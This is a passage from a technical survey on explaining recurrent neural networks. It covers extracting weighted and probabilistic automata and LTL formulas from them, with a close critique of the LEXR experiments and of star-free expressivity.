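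Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction*, address the problem that the next cell can depend on more than the current one. They group the hidden vectors into clusters with k-means and write each training text as the sequence of clusters that the network visits, followed by the network's task label, such as "positive". They arrange these sequences in a tree with a count at each node. In their example, 80 of 100 sequences begin with cluster a, and 50 of those continue with another a, so the probability of that transition is 50/80 = 0.625.

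An existing learning algorithm, AAlergia, then merges nodes of the tree. Two nodes can merge if they end in the same cluster and the probabilities of their continuations differ by no more than a tolerance, which shrinks as the counts grow. If a cluster leads to different futures after different histories, its nodes stay separate and the cluster gets several states. The procedure starts with two clusters and adds one at a time until the automaton agrees with the network as often as the user requires, or time runs out.

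For GRUs with two clusters, the automata had five states: a start state, one state per cluster and one per label. Five is the minimum, so with two clusters the method gives an ordinary Markov chain over the clusters. With ten clusters, the automaton for a set of IMDB film reviews had 1,505 states. The paper suggests that such growth can occur because a cluster behaves differently in different contexts, but that on IMDB the algorithm may also have failed to find a concise model.

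One review in the data calls a film "a fine little amuse-bouche". Once common words are removed, the network reads nine words. It is in cluster 1 after each of the first three words and in cluster 0 after each of the other six, which start with "fine". From the state this sequence reaches, the automaton gives "positive" a probability of 0.85. The automaton shows that the network changed clusters at "fine" but does not explain why.

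Dong and colleagues tested the method on 20 networks, an LSTM and a GRU for each of ten datasets: the seven Tomita grammars, balanced parentheses, and film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and IMDB. On average, the automata gave the same label as the network on about 94% of test inputs. In a separate comparison, the probabilistic automata agreed with the networks on 89% of Rotten Tomatoes reviews and 96% of IMDB reviews, while deterministic automata that kept only the most frequent transition agreed on 64% and 62%. The L*-based method of Weiss and colleagues did about three percentage points better on the artificial languages. It did not finish within the 400-second limit on the reviews, which have vocabularies of 20,995 and 388,441 words.

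These agreement figures are not directly comparable. An automaton from L* reads the string, but the automaton of Dong and colleagues reads the clusters that the network visits, which requires running the network first. The last cluster contains the hidden vector from which the network computes its label, and in the five-state automata the predicted label depends only on that cluster. For these automata, high agreement shows that the clusters separate the two labels well at the end of a text, but it gives little information about how the text led there.

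### Weights instead of states

Splitting clusters by history can take a very large number of states. A weighted automaton takes a different approach and keeps a weight on every state at once. It has n states, a vector α of initial weights, a vector β of final weights, and an n × n matrix A(σ) for each symbol σ. It assigns to the string w = w₁…wₙ, here with as many symbols as subscripts and not necessarily as many as states, the number

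f(w) = αᵀ A(w₁) A(w₂) … A(wₙ) β.

Reading a symbol multiplies the current row of weights by that symbol's matrix, and β turns the final row into one number. Equivalently, f(w) is the sum of the weights of all paths through the states that spell w, where a path's weight is the product of the weights along it. A DFA is the special case in which α has a single 1 for the start state, each row of each matrix has a single 1 for the next state, and β has a 1 for each accepting state.

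A weighted automaton with finitely many states can produce infinitely many different outputs, whereas a deterministic machine with finitely many states can produce only finitely many. For example, let α = (1, 0) and β = (0, 1), let the matrix for a have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and let the matrix for b have rows (1, −1) and (0, 1). After any string, the row of weights is (1, d), where d is the number of a's minus the number of b's, so the automaton outputs d using only two states.

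If the weights are probabilities, the automaton is probabilistic. Its α is a distribution over states, and entry (i, j) of A(σ) is the probability of emitting σ and moving from state i to state j. In *Recurrent Neural Language Models and Weighted Automata*, Marzouk and de la Higuera (2021) compare types of weighted automata. General weighted automata can express the most but, unlike probabilistic automata, cannot generate text directly. Deterministic probabilistic automata, which allow at most one transition per state and symbol, are easy to read but express the least.

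The Myhill–Nerode theorem has a counterpart for weighted automata. The Hankel matrix of f is an infinite table with a row for every prefix u, a column for every continuation v, and f(uv) in each entry. For a yes-or-no language, the minimal DFA has one state per distinct row. For a numerical function, the minimal number of states in a weighted automaton is the rank of the table, which is the largest number of linearly independent rows. In the example above, different values of d give different rows, but every row is a linear combination of the same two, so the rank is 2.

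Rabusseau, Li and Precup (2018), in *Connecting Weighted Automata and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning*, show that a weighted automaton is itself a recurrent network. If a second-order network, with its separate weight matrix for each symbol, has no nonlinear activation function, its update is simply

hₜ = A(wₜ)ᵀ hₜ₋₁.

This is the same multiplication by a symbol's matrix, written for a column vector instead of a row vector. With h₀ = α and a readout that multiplies by β, the network computes f. Their theorem is that a linear second-order network with n hidden units can compute any function that a weighted automaton with n states computes, and vice versa if the inputs are one-hot vectors (a 1 for the current symbol and 0 elsewhere). The network can also take other vectors as input, so it naturally extends weighted automata to continuous data.

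This kind of network can be translated into an automaton exactly and without clustering, but the automaton is no easier to understand than the network because it consists of the same numbers. Those numbers also aren't unique. For any invertible matrix P, replacing α by Pᵀα, each A(σ) by P⁻¹A(σ)P, and β by P⁻¹β leaves the function unchanged, because the P's cancel in the product. Two minimal weighted automata for the same function can therefore look completely different, whereas two minimal DFAs for the same language differ only in the names of their states. Networks in practical use have nonlinear activations and gates, so a weighted automaton can usually only approximate them.

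### Extracting a weighted automaton

Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian (2018), in *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata*, build the approximation from a finite part of the Hankel matrix, using only the network's outputs:

1. Draw random strings, and collect their prefixes and suffixes.
2. Query the network for f(uv) for each prefix u and suffix v, which gives a matrix H. Do the same for f(uσv) with each symbol σ in the middle, which gives matrices H(σ).
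3. Use a singular value decomposition to write H approximately as a product PS, where P has r columns and S has r rows. The user chooses r, the number of states.
4. Solve for the automaton: A(σ) = P⁺ H(σ) S⁺, where ⁺ denotes the pseudo-inverse.

This works because each row of P acts as the automaton's row of weights after a prefix, and each column of S turns such a row into a number for a given suffix. Inserting σ between the prefix and suffix should multiply the row by A(σ), so H(σ) should equal P A(σ) S. The initial and final weights follow in the same way from the entries for the empty prefix and empty suffix. *Connecting Weighted Automata, Tensor Networks and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning* (2020) uses further structure in the Hankel matrix to scale such methods to very large tables.

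Ayache and colleagues tested the method on GRU networks trained to predict the next symbol in 48 synthetic problems and two real datasets, one of English verbs and one of fuel sensor readings from trucks. They used automata with up to 100 states. Among other measures, they compared perplexity, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the strings it is tested on. The network's perplexity divided by the automaton's would be 1 if the two did equally well. On the synthetic test sets, this ratio was above 0.93 for all but two of the problems in their results table, where it was 0.37 and 0.75.

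Another measure compares the automaton's five most likely next symbols with the network's at each step, and gives 1 for a perfect ranking. Of the 47 problems in the table, 28 scored above 0.9, but six scored below 0.6. Problem 34 had an almost perfect perplexity ratio of 0.999 but a ranking score of only 0.57. Its automaton also gave 41% of the test strings a negative weight, which cannot be a probability. The researchers replaced negative weights with 10⁻³⁰ before calculating perplexity. Their formula weights each string by its probability, so very unlikely strings barely affect the result. An automaton can therefore have a good perplexity and still make many wrong predictions. The scores are also optimistic because they are the best over many settings, picked on the same test strings.

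The method can give up some accuracy for a smaller automaton. On problem 24, an automaton with five states scored above 0.998 on both measures. But weighted automata are nondeterministic, and Ayache and colleagues concede that this makes them harder to read as the number of states grows.

Okudono, Waga and colleagues (2019), in *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces*, also look inside the network. They use a version of L* that learns weighted automata, and search for counterexamples using a function p that predicts the automaton's weights from the network's hidden vector. They fit p by regression to the strings examined so far. It serves the same purpose as the map φ from hidden states to cells, but its values are vectors. If p places a new string close to many strings already examined, the search does not extend that string. The search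 prioritizes the regions it has explored least, and returns any string on which the outputs of the network and the automaton differ by at least 0.05.

On LSTMs trained to imitate random weighted automata with 10 to 20 states, one setting of the method had a mean squared error of about 0.00044, or a typical error of about 0.02 on outputs between 0 and 1. An undirected search did as well in about the same time when the training strings were uniformly random. The regression helped more when the training strings excluded certain patterns. The extracted automata were larger than the originals, averaging 38 states for the largest originals, which had 20 states and 15 symbols. The extracted automata ran about 1,300 times faster than the networks.

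Okudono and colleagues also trained a network on a function that no weighted automaton computes. The function gives 0 to strings with unbalanced parentheses and 1 − (1/2)^N to balanced ones, where N is the nesting depth. The automaton extracted with a small search handled nesting to depth one, and a larger search produced one that handled depth two. Both automata had a readable structure, but neither contained the general rule.

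No algorithm can determine in general whether an extracted automaton matches a network exactly, meaning that both give every string the same probability. Marzouk and de la Higuera report a proof of this for probabilistic automata and recurrent language models with ReLU units, which set negative values to zero. If the language model's probabilities for all finite strings add up to 1, an algorithm can decide whether the automaton's and the model's probabilities differ by more than a given amount for at least one string. But this problem is NP-hard even when string length is limited.

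### Belief states

The rows of weights in a probabilistic automaton can be interpreted in terms of belief states. Suppose a source moves between hidden states and emits symbols, and an observer sees only the symbols. The observer's belief state is the probability distribution over the hidden states, given the symbols so far. Such a source is a hidden Markov model, and Marzouk cites a proof that these models are equivalent to probabilistic automata.

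Consider a source with two states, A and B. From A it always emits 1, then stays in A or moves to B with probability 1/2 each. From B it either emits 1 and stays or emits 0 and returns to A, also with probability 1/2 each. Only the move from B to A emits a 0, so an observer who sees a 0 knows the source is in A, and each 1 after that makes B more likely.

Let b be the probability of B. The next symbol is 0 with probability b/2, and 1 with probability 1 − b/2. The source can emit a 1 and end in B in two ways, with probability (1 − b)/2 from A and b/2 from B, which add up to 1/2. By Bayes' rule, the belief after a 1 is therefore

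b' = (1/2) / (1 − b/2) = 1/(2 − b).

Starting from b = 0, this gives 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on.

| Number of 1s since the last 0 | Belief in B | Probability that the next symbol is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 3/8 |
| k | k/(k + 1) | k/(2(k + 1)) |

Every value of k gives a different prediction, so a deterministic machine that predicts exactly must have infinitely many states, one for each k, although the source has only two. The source is nondeterministic because when it emits a 1 from state A, that symbol does not determine the next state.

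A weighted automaton needs only two states. Let T₁ be the matrix for the symbol 1, with rows (1/2, 1/2) and (0, 1/2), and T₀ the matrix for 0, with rows (0, 0) and (1/2, 0). After a 0, the row of weights is proportional to (1, 0). Multiplying (1, 0) by T₁^k gives (1/2^k, k/2^k). These weights sum to (k + 1)/2^k, the probability of seeing k ones in a row after a 0. Dividing by that sum gives the belief, 1/(k + 1) for A and k/(k + 1) for B. Multiplying by the matrices is therefore Bayesian updating without the division, which is needed only when making a prediction.

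A deterministic machine with finitely many states can approximate this source with small errors, because the probability of a 0 approaches 1/2 as the run of 1s grows. A machine that treats all runs of 49 or more 1s alike has 50 states, and its probabilities are never off by more than 0.01. An automaton extracted from a network that had learned this source might look similar, with a long chain of states whose probabilities differ slightly. It would predict well, but it would not show that two states and a rule for updating beliefs generate the whole chain.

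A network that predicts such a source perfectly must give different hidden vectors to prefixes that require different predictions, whether of the next symbol or of later ones. For the two-state source, the hidden vector must therefore determine the belief. Accurate prediction does not require that relation to be simple, and the beliefs could lie along a tangled curve in the hidden space. Researchers have tested whether the relation is linear by fitting a linear map from a trained network's internal vectors to the beliefs calculated from the known source. With three hidden states, the possible beliefs fill a triangle, and those that occur can form a fractal, which is easy to recognise if the map recovers it.

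Most of this work has used transformers, which process all earlier symbols directly instead of carrying a hidden state from step to step. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) found that a linear map recovered the beliefs, including a fractal pattern they form, from the vectors passed between a transformer's layers. In some cases, the information was spread over several layers. The vectors also distinguished beliefs that give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions further ahead. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) examined how attention, which processes all positions in parallel, approximates Bayesian updating one symbol at a time.

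In *Neural Networks Leverage Nominally Quantum and Post-Quantum Representations* (2025), Riechers, Elliott and Shai trained recurrent networks and transformers on sources that no finite hidden Markov model can generate. These sources have compact descriptions in more general linear models, whose weights, like those of a weighted automaton, need not be probabilities. The networks' internal vectors reflected the geometry of these compact models, largely regardless of architecture.

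Recovering belief states from a recurrent network's hidden vectors with a linear map is more informative than a good match on outputs, because it concerns the network's internal states. But it does not prove that the network uses those beliefs to make its predictions. The method also needs a source whose hidden states the researchers already know. It can test a proposed account of a network trained on artificial data, but not one trained on film reviews or speech, because nobody can write down the correct beliefs for those sources.

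## Extracting temporal-logic formulas from a network

Ghosh and Neider extract formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL), such as G(a → X b) for the running example, with a program called LEXR ("LTL explains RNNs"). LEXR uses only the network's classifications of strings, not its hidden states.

### LTL on finite strings

LTL formulas consist of the symbols of the alphabet, the usual logical connectives, and two basic temporal operators, X ("next") and U ("until"). A formula is true or false at each position of a string u₁…uₙ:

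- The formula a is true at position i if uᵢ is a.
- X φ is true at i if i < n and φ is true at i + 1.
- φ₁ U φ₂ is true at i if φ₂ is true at some position j, with i ≤ j ≤ n, and φ₁ is true at every position from i to j − 1.

The other two operators are abbreviations. F φ, "φ at some point", stands for ⊤ U φ, where ⊤ is true at every position. G φ, "always φ", stands for ¬F ¬φ. A string satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 1.

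A program can check this by working from the smallest subformulas to the largest. For G(a → X b) and the string acb, it fills in this table:

| Subformula | Position 1 (a) | Position 2 (c) | Position 3 (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | true | false | false |
| b | false | false | true |
| X b | false | true | false |
| a → X b | false | true | true |
| G(a → X b) | false | true | true |

The last row is false at position 1, so acb does not satisfy the formula. The formula has five distinct subformulas, one per row, so its size is 5 by Ghosh and Neider's measure.

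X b is false at the last position of a string because no next symbol exists, so G(a → X b) rejects ca, as the three-state automaton does. Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues (2025), in *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover*, call this operator "strong next" and distinguish it from "weak next", which is always true at the last position. With weak next, the same formula would accept ca. The two operators are equivalent on infinite strings, for which LTL was originally intended, so readers who know LTL from that setting can easily misread a formula about finite strings.

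### How LEXR finds a formula

In LEXR, the user first writes a query, an LTL formula ψ that selects the inputs of interest. L*'s membership queries, by contrast, are single strings. LEXR then looks for a formula φ that accepts a string exactly when the network accepts it and it satisfies ψ. Suppose a network accepts the strings that consist only of a's or only of b's. For the query F a, which selects strings containing an a, the right answer is G a. The query ⊤ selects all strings, so the right answer describes the network's entire language.

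LEXR searches for φ in a loop:

1. A learner proposes the smallest formula consistent with the counterexamples collected so far. At the start there are none.
2. A verifier draws random strings. For each one, it runs the network and evaluates φ and ψ.
3. If φ gives the wrong answer on a string, the verifier returns that string to the learner with the correct label, and the loop starts again.
4. If φ is right on every string drawn, LEXR returns it.

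The learner adapts an algorithm that Neider and Ivan Gavran published in 2018. In *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, Neider and Roy (2025) explain how this algorithm turns the search into a satisfiability (SAT) problem, in which a solver looks for true-or-false values that meet a list of constraints. For a formula of size n, some variables record the symbol or operator of each of its n subformulas and which smaller subformulas it applies to. Other variables record whether each subformula is true at each position of each example, as in the table above. The constraints require the formula to be well formed, the table to follow the semantics, and the top-level formula to be true at position 1 of the accepted examples and false at position 1 of the rejected ones. If the solver finds a solution, the learner can read the formula from it. Otherwise, no formula of that size fits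 the examples. LEXR uses binary search to find the smallest n that works.

The task would be trivial if the formula did not have to be small. Neider and Roy point out that one can always write a long formula that spells out the positions at which accepted and rejected examples differ. Such a formula would fit the examples perfectly but probably misclassify a new string.

### What the guarantee covers

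The user chooses an error tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. In round i, the verifier draws

rᵢ = (1/ε)(i ln 2 − ln δ)

strings, rounded up. If a proposed formula is wrong with probability at least ε, the chance that r independent strings all miss its errors is at most (1 − ε)^r, which is at most e^(−εr). The formula for rᵢ makes this no greater than δ/2^i. Over all rounds, these chances add up to at most δ. So if LEXR returns a formula, its error is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

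For ε = δ = 0.05, the verifier draws 74 strings in round 1, and this number grows by about 14 each round, reaching 199 in round 10. It does not depend on the size of the network, the alphabet or the formula.

The guarantee only covers strings from the verifier's distribution. It also averages over all of those strings, including those outside the query, so it can be uninformative when the query is narrow. Suppose the verifier draws strings of length ten over {a, b, c} uniformly and the user asks about those without a b, which make up only 1.7% of the total. The formula ⊥ ("false"), which accepts nothing, would then have an error of at most 1.7%, even if the network accepted every string in the query. For the guarantee to be informative about a narrow query, the verifier must sample from that query often.

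The guarantee also does not apply when LEXR runs out of time and returns its latest proposal. Ghosh and Neider derive a weaker bound for this case from the number of counterexamples in the last round, but report that it can exceed 1 in practice, which makes it useless.

### Results on six networks

Ghosh and Neider tested LEXR on six LSTM networks, each with three layers and ten hidden units. Three had learned the artificial languages F a, F(a ∧ X b) and G(a → X b) over the alphabet {a, b, c}. The other three had learned balanced parentheses, a pattern for email addresses, and the alternating bit protocol, a simple scheme for acknowledging messages. All six classified more than 99.9% of their test strings correctly.

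The researchers set ε and δ to 0.05, stopped each run after 400 seconds and repeated each experiment 250 times. They compared against a 2018 method by Mayr and Yovine, which learns automata with L* and replaces the equivalence query with a similar random test. Accuracy is the proportion of separate test strings on which the explanation gives the correct answer for the network and query together.

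For the network trained on F a, LEXR's formulas were 100% accurate on all eleven queries. For example, given the query F b, LEXR returned F a ∧ F b after an average of 13.5 seconds and about 1,400 random strings, roughly the number of strings the sampling formula requires for ten rounds.

LEXR failed on the query F c for the network trained on F(a ∧ X b), "somewhere, an a is immediately followed by b". The correct answer, F c ∧ F(a ∧ X b), has eight subformulas. At the time limit, LEXR's formulas had an average size of 6.9 and an accuracy of 56.9%, while the automata had an average of 43.7 states and an accuracy of 99.0%. A typical formula, F(X b) ∧ (a U ¬X b), does not mention c and accepts ab, which the query excludes.

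However, LEXR had already solved the harder part of this problem. With the query ⊤, it found F(a ∧ X b) for the same network in 16 seconds, with 100% accuracy, and the user could then add "∧ F c" by hand. LEXR has to find "∧ F c" itself because its explanations may accept only strings that satisfy the query, so each one must restate the query. If an explanation had to agree with the network only on strings that satisfy the query, it would not need to restate the query, and F(a ∧ X b) would be a correct answer.

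Queries should be more useful when the network's whole language is too complicated for a small formula. Balanced parentheses are one example, since no LTL formula fully describes them. LEXR reached 100% accuracy on nine of the twelve queries about the parentheses network, but these were easy. For six of the nine, such as "the string starts with a right parenthesis", LEXR returned ⊥ because the network accepted no string that the query allowed. For the other three of the nine, the formula only excluded parentheses. On the three queries outside this group, LEXR always ran out of time, and its accuracy averaged 54%. Judging by the formulas in the paper's appendix, these were the only queries that allow strings with matched parentheses. The nine successful results are useful checks on the network, but they do not explain how it handles nesting.

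On the email network, LEXR exposed an error without describing it well. Valid addresses in the training language start with a letter, so a query for addresses that start with a digit should return ⊥. LEXR instead returned a formula with five X's in front of a dot, which means that the sixth symbol is a dot. Ghosh and Neider interpret this as describing the addresses starting with a digit that the network accepts. But the formula also accepts strings that start with a letter, which the query excludes, so it cannot be an exact answer. The counterexamples are better evidence of the error, because the verifier found several strings starting with a digit that the network accepted, although the network had scored 99.97% on about 3,800 test strings.

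### Two explanations of the same network

The network trained on G(a → X b) gave the most instructive result. For the query ⊤, LEXR returned

G((X(c U b)) U (b ∨ c)).

This formula is equivalent to the simpler G(a → X(c U b)), "after every a, the next symbol other than c is b". At a position with b or c, the part of the original after G is true immediately. At a position with a, that part requires X(c U b), meaning that zero or more c's come next, followed by a b. The next symbol is then b or c, so the outer U is satisfied too. According to this explanation, the network also accepts strings in which c's separate an a from its b.

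Both versions have seven subformulas, so choosing the smallest formula does not favour the readable one. *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (2024) describes a learner that accepts constraints on the formula as well as examples. A user could perhaps require the form G(a → …), but the learner is for infinite strings that end in a repeating loop, so it would need adapting.

The same fault is at least as easy to see in the automaton. In the table for the running example, c leads from Waiting to Dead. If only that entry changes, so that c leads from Waiting back to Waiting, the table describes exactly the language of G(a → X(c U b)). The automaton still has three states, and a reader who compares it with the intended one sees one changed transition.

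The evidence for this fault includes a 34-symbol string that the network accepted even though the string violates G(a → X b). Three of its four a's are immediately followed by b, and the fourth is followed by cb. This shows that the network made an error, but not that it always accepts c's between an a and a b.

LEXR's answer to another query about this network contradicts the first one. For the query F a, it returned a formula equivalent to F a ∧ G(a → (a U b)), which means "there is an a, and every run of a's is immediately followed by b". This formula accepts aab and rejects acb, while the formula for ⊤ does the opposite. The two explanations should agree on these strings, because both contain an a and therefore satisfy the query F a.

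Ghosh and Neider report that LEXR's formulas for this network all passed the verifier. They could all pass because the guarantee tolerates errors on up to 5% of strings. G(a → X b) and G(a → X(c U b)) disagree on 8.8% of uniformly random strings of length 10, which the verifier would probably detect. At length 20 they disagree on only 3.6%, and the formula that allows repeated a's differs from G(a → X b) on the same proportion. If the verifier drew strings of length 20, either of the other two formulas could pass as an explanation of a network that had learned G(a → X b) perfectly.

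LEXR's learner does not tolerate any errors. Once the verifier returns one accepted string that violates G(a → X b), the learner can never propose that formula again, even if the network makes no other mistake. Neider and Roy's survey covers learners that handle noisy data by looking for a small formula that misclassifies as few examples as possible. With such a learner, LEXR could return G(a → X b) with a list of exceptions, which may more accurately describe a network that has nearly learned a simple rule.

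### Are formulas better than automata?

Ghosh and Neider conclude that their formulas are about as accurate as the automata they extracted and much smaller on average. But those automata were often much larger than necessary. The table below gives the size of the correct formula, the number of states in the minimal automaton, and the average number of states in the extracted automata.

| Network trained on | Query | Correct formula | Subformulas | States needed | States extracted |
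|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F a | ⊤ | F a | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| F a | F b | F a ∧ F b | 5 | 4 | 27.3 |
| F a | ⊥ | ⊥ | 1 | 1 | 80.9 |
| F(a ∧ X b) | ⊤ | F(a ∧ X b) | 5 | 3 | 3.0 |
| F(a ∧ X b) | F c | F c ∧ F(a ∧ X b) | 8 | 6 | 43.7 |
| F(a ∧ X b) | ⊥ | ⊥ | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

For these languages, the minimal automaton never has more states than the formula has subformulas. For F a ∧ F b, four states are enough, because the automaton only has to track whether an a has occurred and whether a b has occurred. The two counts are not directly comparable as measures of readability, since each state also has a row of transitions.

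The results for ⊥ suggest a problem with the comparison. No string satisfies ⊥, so the correct answer is the empty language, whatever the network does. L* adds a state only when two prefixes get different answers on some continuation. For the empty language, every answer is "reject", so L* should never need a second state. It produced 80.9 states on average, so at least some of the answers it received were incorrect for the empty language.

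Ghosh and Neider say they modified Mayr and Yovine's method to handle queries. One possible explanation is that the membership queries still went to the unrestricted network and only the random test applied the user's query. L* would then receive contradictory answers and keep adding states. This would fit all the rows of the table. The two ⊤ queries exclude nothing, so they cause no contradiction. The network trained on F(a ∧ X b) rejects the empty string and every single symbol, so L* would start with an automaton that rejects everything, which is already the correct answer for ⊥. This explanation is a conjecture about the program, but the formalism cannot be the cause, because a one-state automaton describes the empty language exactly.

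The automata did well on the queries for the whole language, which avoid this problem. For the networks trained on F a and F(a ∧ X b), the extracted automata were minimal and 100% accurate, like the formulas. Extracting the automata took 0.29 and 0.39 seconds, while LEXR took 3.09 and 15.98 seconds. For the network trained on G(a → X b), the automata were more accurate than the formulas. So the experiments mostly compare two learning programs and do not show that formulas are a better way to describe these networks.

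LEXR's prototype translates every formula it proposes into an automaton to test strings, so it could easily show the user both.

### Faster ways to learn formulas

The learner accounts for most of LEXR's running time, taking 11.1 of the 13.5 seconds for F a ∧ F b. Finding a smallest LTL formula that fits a set of examples is NP-complete, even for some fragments of LTL, so no method is likely to be fast on every input. But researchers have made the search much faster in practice.

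Raha, Roy and colleagues, in *Scalable Anytime Algorithms for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic*, make learning faster by leaving out the U operator. Their tool, Scarlet, outputs a first formula that fits and then smaller ones as it finds them. It could learn F a ∧ F b or G(a → X b) but not express c U b directly.

In 2024, Valizadeh, Fijalkow and Berger published a method that enumerates formulas from smallest to largest on a graphics processor. It stores each row of a truth table, like the one for acb above, as a string of bits, so it can evaluate X by shifting the bits one place. If two formulas have the same truth values at every position of every example, the method keeps only one, because replacing one with the other inside a larger formula would not change that formula's truth values on the examples.

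Bathie and colleagues use the same enumeration on an ordinary processor in a tool called Bolt. The number of formulas grows so quickly that enumeration becomes impractical soon after size 8 (the number of nodes in a formula's syntax tree). At that point, Bolt stops creating new temporal subformulas and only combines existing ones with "and" and "or", keeping the 100 most promising combinations of each size. Bolt can then build much larger formulas, but it can no longer guarantee that its result is the smallest.

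In a test on 15,595 tasks with a limit of 60 seconds each, Bolt solved 14,374 and Scarlet 11,468. Bolt was more than 100 times faster on over 70% of the tasks, and its formulas were at least as small in 98% of cases. On the 11,038 tasks that both Bolt and the graphics-processor method could run, the graphics-processor method solved 10,948 and Bolt 10,259. The formula that LEXR failed to find for the query F c has eight nodes, which is within the range that Bolt searches exhaustively. However, most of the test tasks come from known LTL formulas, whereas a trained network's language may have no formula of a reasonable size.

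LEXR also relies on random strings to expose errors, a weakness that a faster learner would not remove. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, choose test strings deliberately. Their learner keeps a list of all formulas up to a given size that fit the examples so far. It picks two of these formulas, searches for a string that satisfies only one of them, and queries a "teacher" on whether that string is acceptable. Either answer eliminates at least one formula. If no such string exists, the two formulas are equivalent, and the learner drops one without a query.

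For the network trained on G(a → X b), a learner of this kind could compare that formula with G(a → X(c U b)). The shortest string on which the two formulas differ is acb. Running the network on this string would give direct evidence of whether it accepts a c between a and b. LEXR's verifier, by contrast, found the problem in a random string of 34 symbols. The string aab would similarly test the other explanation.

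Roy and Huang simulated the teacher with a program that knew the target formula instead of using a network. Their 20 targets for unrestricted strings included G(a → X b) and G(a → X(a U b)), which has the same form as the formula LEXR found. The learner identified every target in all five runs when it compared all the remaining candidates. Targets of size 5 took an average of 15.7 labelled strings and 0.10 seconds, and targets of size 7 took 20.9 strings and about 8 seconds. With SAT solving instead of enumeration, runs for size 7 took about two and a half times as long.

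These results assume that at least one candidate formula matches the network, which may not be true of a trained network. Roy and Huang set the maximum candidate size to one more than the size of the target, so the correct formula was always among the candidates. If no formula within the chosen size limit matches the network, the learner may eliminate every candidate or return one that only happens to fit the strings it has tried.

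Random tests can still provide a guarantee for the final formula. With ε = δ = 0.05, Roy and Huang need 60 tests, fewer than the 74 LEXR needs in its first round, because they test only the final formula. They also measured how often these tests detect a wrong formula, using a version of their learner that compares its current formula with only three others per round and sometimes stops too early. On unrestricted strings, 60 tests detected all 44 wrong formulas. In four simulated environments, such as a taxi that must pick up and deliver a passenger, 60 tests detected only 3 of 135 wrong formulas. The wrong formulas that passed even 300 tests had an estimated error of at most 0.2%, so they satisfied the guarantee without being correct.

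### Work on recurrent networks after LEXR

These faster methods could replace LEXR's learner without much difficulty, since Ghosh and Neider designed LEXR to be modular. However, nobody appears to have published this combination or any other method that extracts LTL formulas from ordinary trained recurrent networks. *A Survey of Model Learning Techniques for Recurrent Neural Networks*, which Neider co-wrote two years after LEXR, is about automata and grammars. The table in Neider and Roy's 2025 survey lists twelve groups of LTL learners, all of which start from sets of example strings.

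Later work has connected recurrent networks and temporal logic in other ways. *RNN Generalization to Omega-Regular Languages* (2025) starts from LTL formulas and trains networks on languages built from them. *Learning Finite Linear Temporal Logic Specifications with a Specialized Neural Operator* (2021) introduces a network component designed so that training produces an LTL formula. In *Differentiable Inference of Temporal Logic Formulas*, Fronda and Abbas (2022) use a recurrent architecture to learn formulas in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for real-valued measurements. They found that different formulas can classify the data about equally well, so a good fit does not show that a formula is the only explanation. Neider has since proposed doing without the network. In *Interpretable Machine Learning via Linear Temporal Logic*, Lutz and Neider (2024) learn formulas directly from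 labelled sequences and use them as the classifier.

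## Which recurrent behaviour temporal logic can express

LEXR looks for an LTL formula without first checking that a suitable one exists. LTL cannot express some regular languages, including "an even number of a's", which a two-state automaton can recognise. Logicians worked out which languages LTL can express in the 1960s and early 1970s, and more recent work shows that some recurrent architectures have the same limits.

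### Star-free languages

A star-free expression builds a language from single symbols and the empty set using union, concatenation and complement. It may not use the star, which stands for "any number of repetitions" in ordinary regular expressions. Complement makes up for part of the loss, because the complement of the empty set is the set of all strings. If All stands for that set, the language of G(a → X b) is the complement of

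All·a ∪ All·aa·All ∪ All·ac·All.

The language consists of the strings that do not end in a and do not contain aa or ac. First-order logic with an order relation on positions can also define this language. The logic's variables stand for positions in the string, and its formulas can express which symbol a position has and which of two positions comes first. A string belongs to the language exactly when, for every position x with an a, there is a later position y with a b and no position between them.

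Star-free expressions, first-order logic and LTL define exactly the same languages. Translating LTL into first-order logic is easy, since each temporal operator is a statement about positions. Translating first-order logic into LTL is much harder, and the central result is a theorem Hans Kamp proved in 1968. *On The Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades* (Knorozova and Ronca, 2023) lists other formalisms with the same power, including past-time temporal logic and counter-free automata.

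Schützenberger proved in 1965 that a regular language L is star-free exactly when there is some number n such that, for all strings x, y and z, xyⁿz belongs to L if and only if xyⁿ⁺¹z does. For the language of G(a → X b), n = 2 works. For the language of strings with an even number of a's, no n works, because exactly one of aⁿ and aⁿ⁺¹ has an even number of a's. A language fails the condition if repeating some string takes its minimal automaton around a cycle of two or more states, which a program can check.

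A direct argument in LTL also shows that it cannot express parity. On strings that contain only a's, the truth of a formula at a position depends only on m, the number of symbols from that position to the end. As m grows, the truth value of every formula eventually stops changing. This holds for the formula a, logical connectives preserve it, and X only shifts the truth values by one. For φ₁ U φ₂, suppose m is large enough that the values of φ₁ and φ₂ no longer change. If φ₂ is true, so is φ₁ U φ₂. If both are false, φ₁ U φ₂ is false. If only φ₁ is true, φ₁ U φ₂ keeps its previous value as m grows. The truth value of "an even number of a's" changes with every additional a, so no formula can match it.

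A language can be star-free even if its usual regular expression contains a star. For example, the Tomita language (10)* is star-free because it contains exactly the strings that do not start with 0, do not end in 1, and have no 00 or 11. The two Tomita languages that Wang and colleagues had the most trouble with both require modular counting, so no LTL formula can express either of them.

### When the automaton is the longer description

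For other languages the formula is far shorter. To require that each of n letters occurs at least once, one can write

F a₁ ∧ F a₂ ∧ … ∧ F aₙ,

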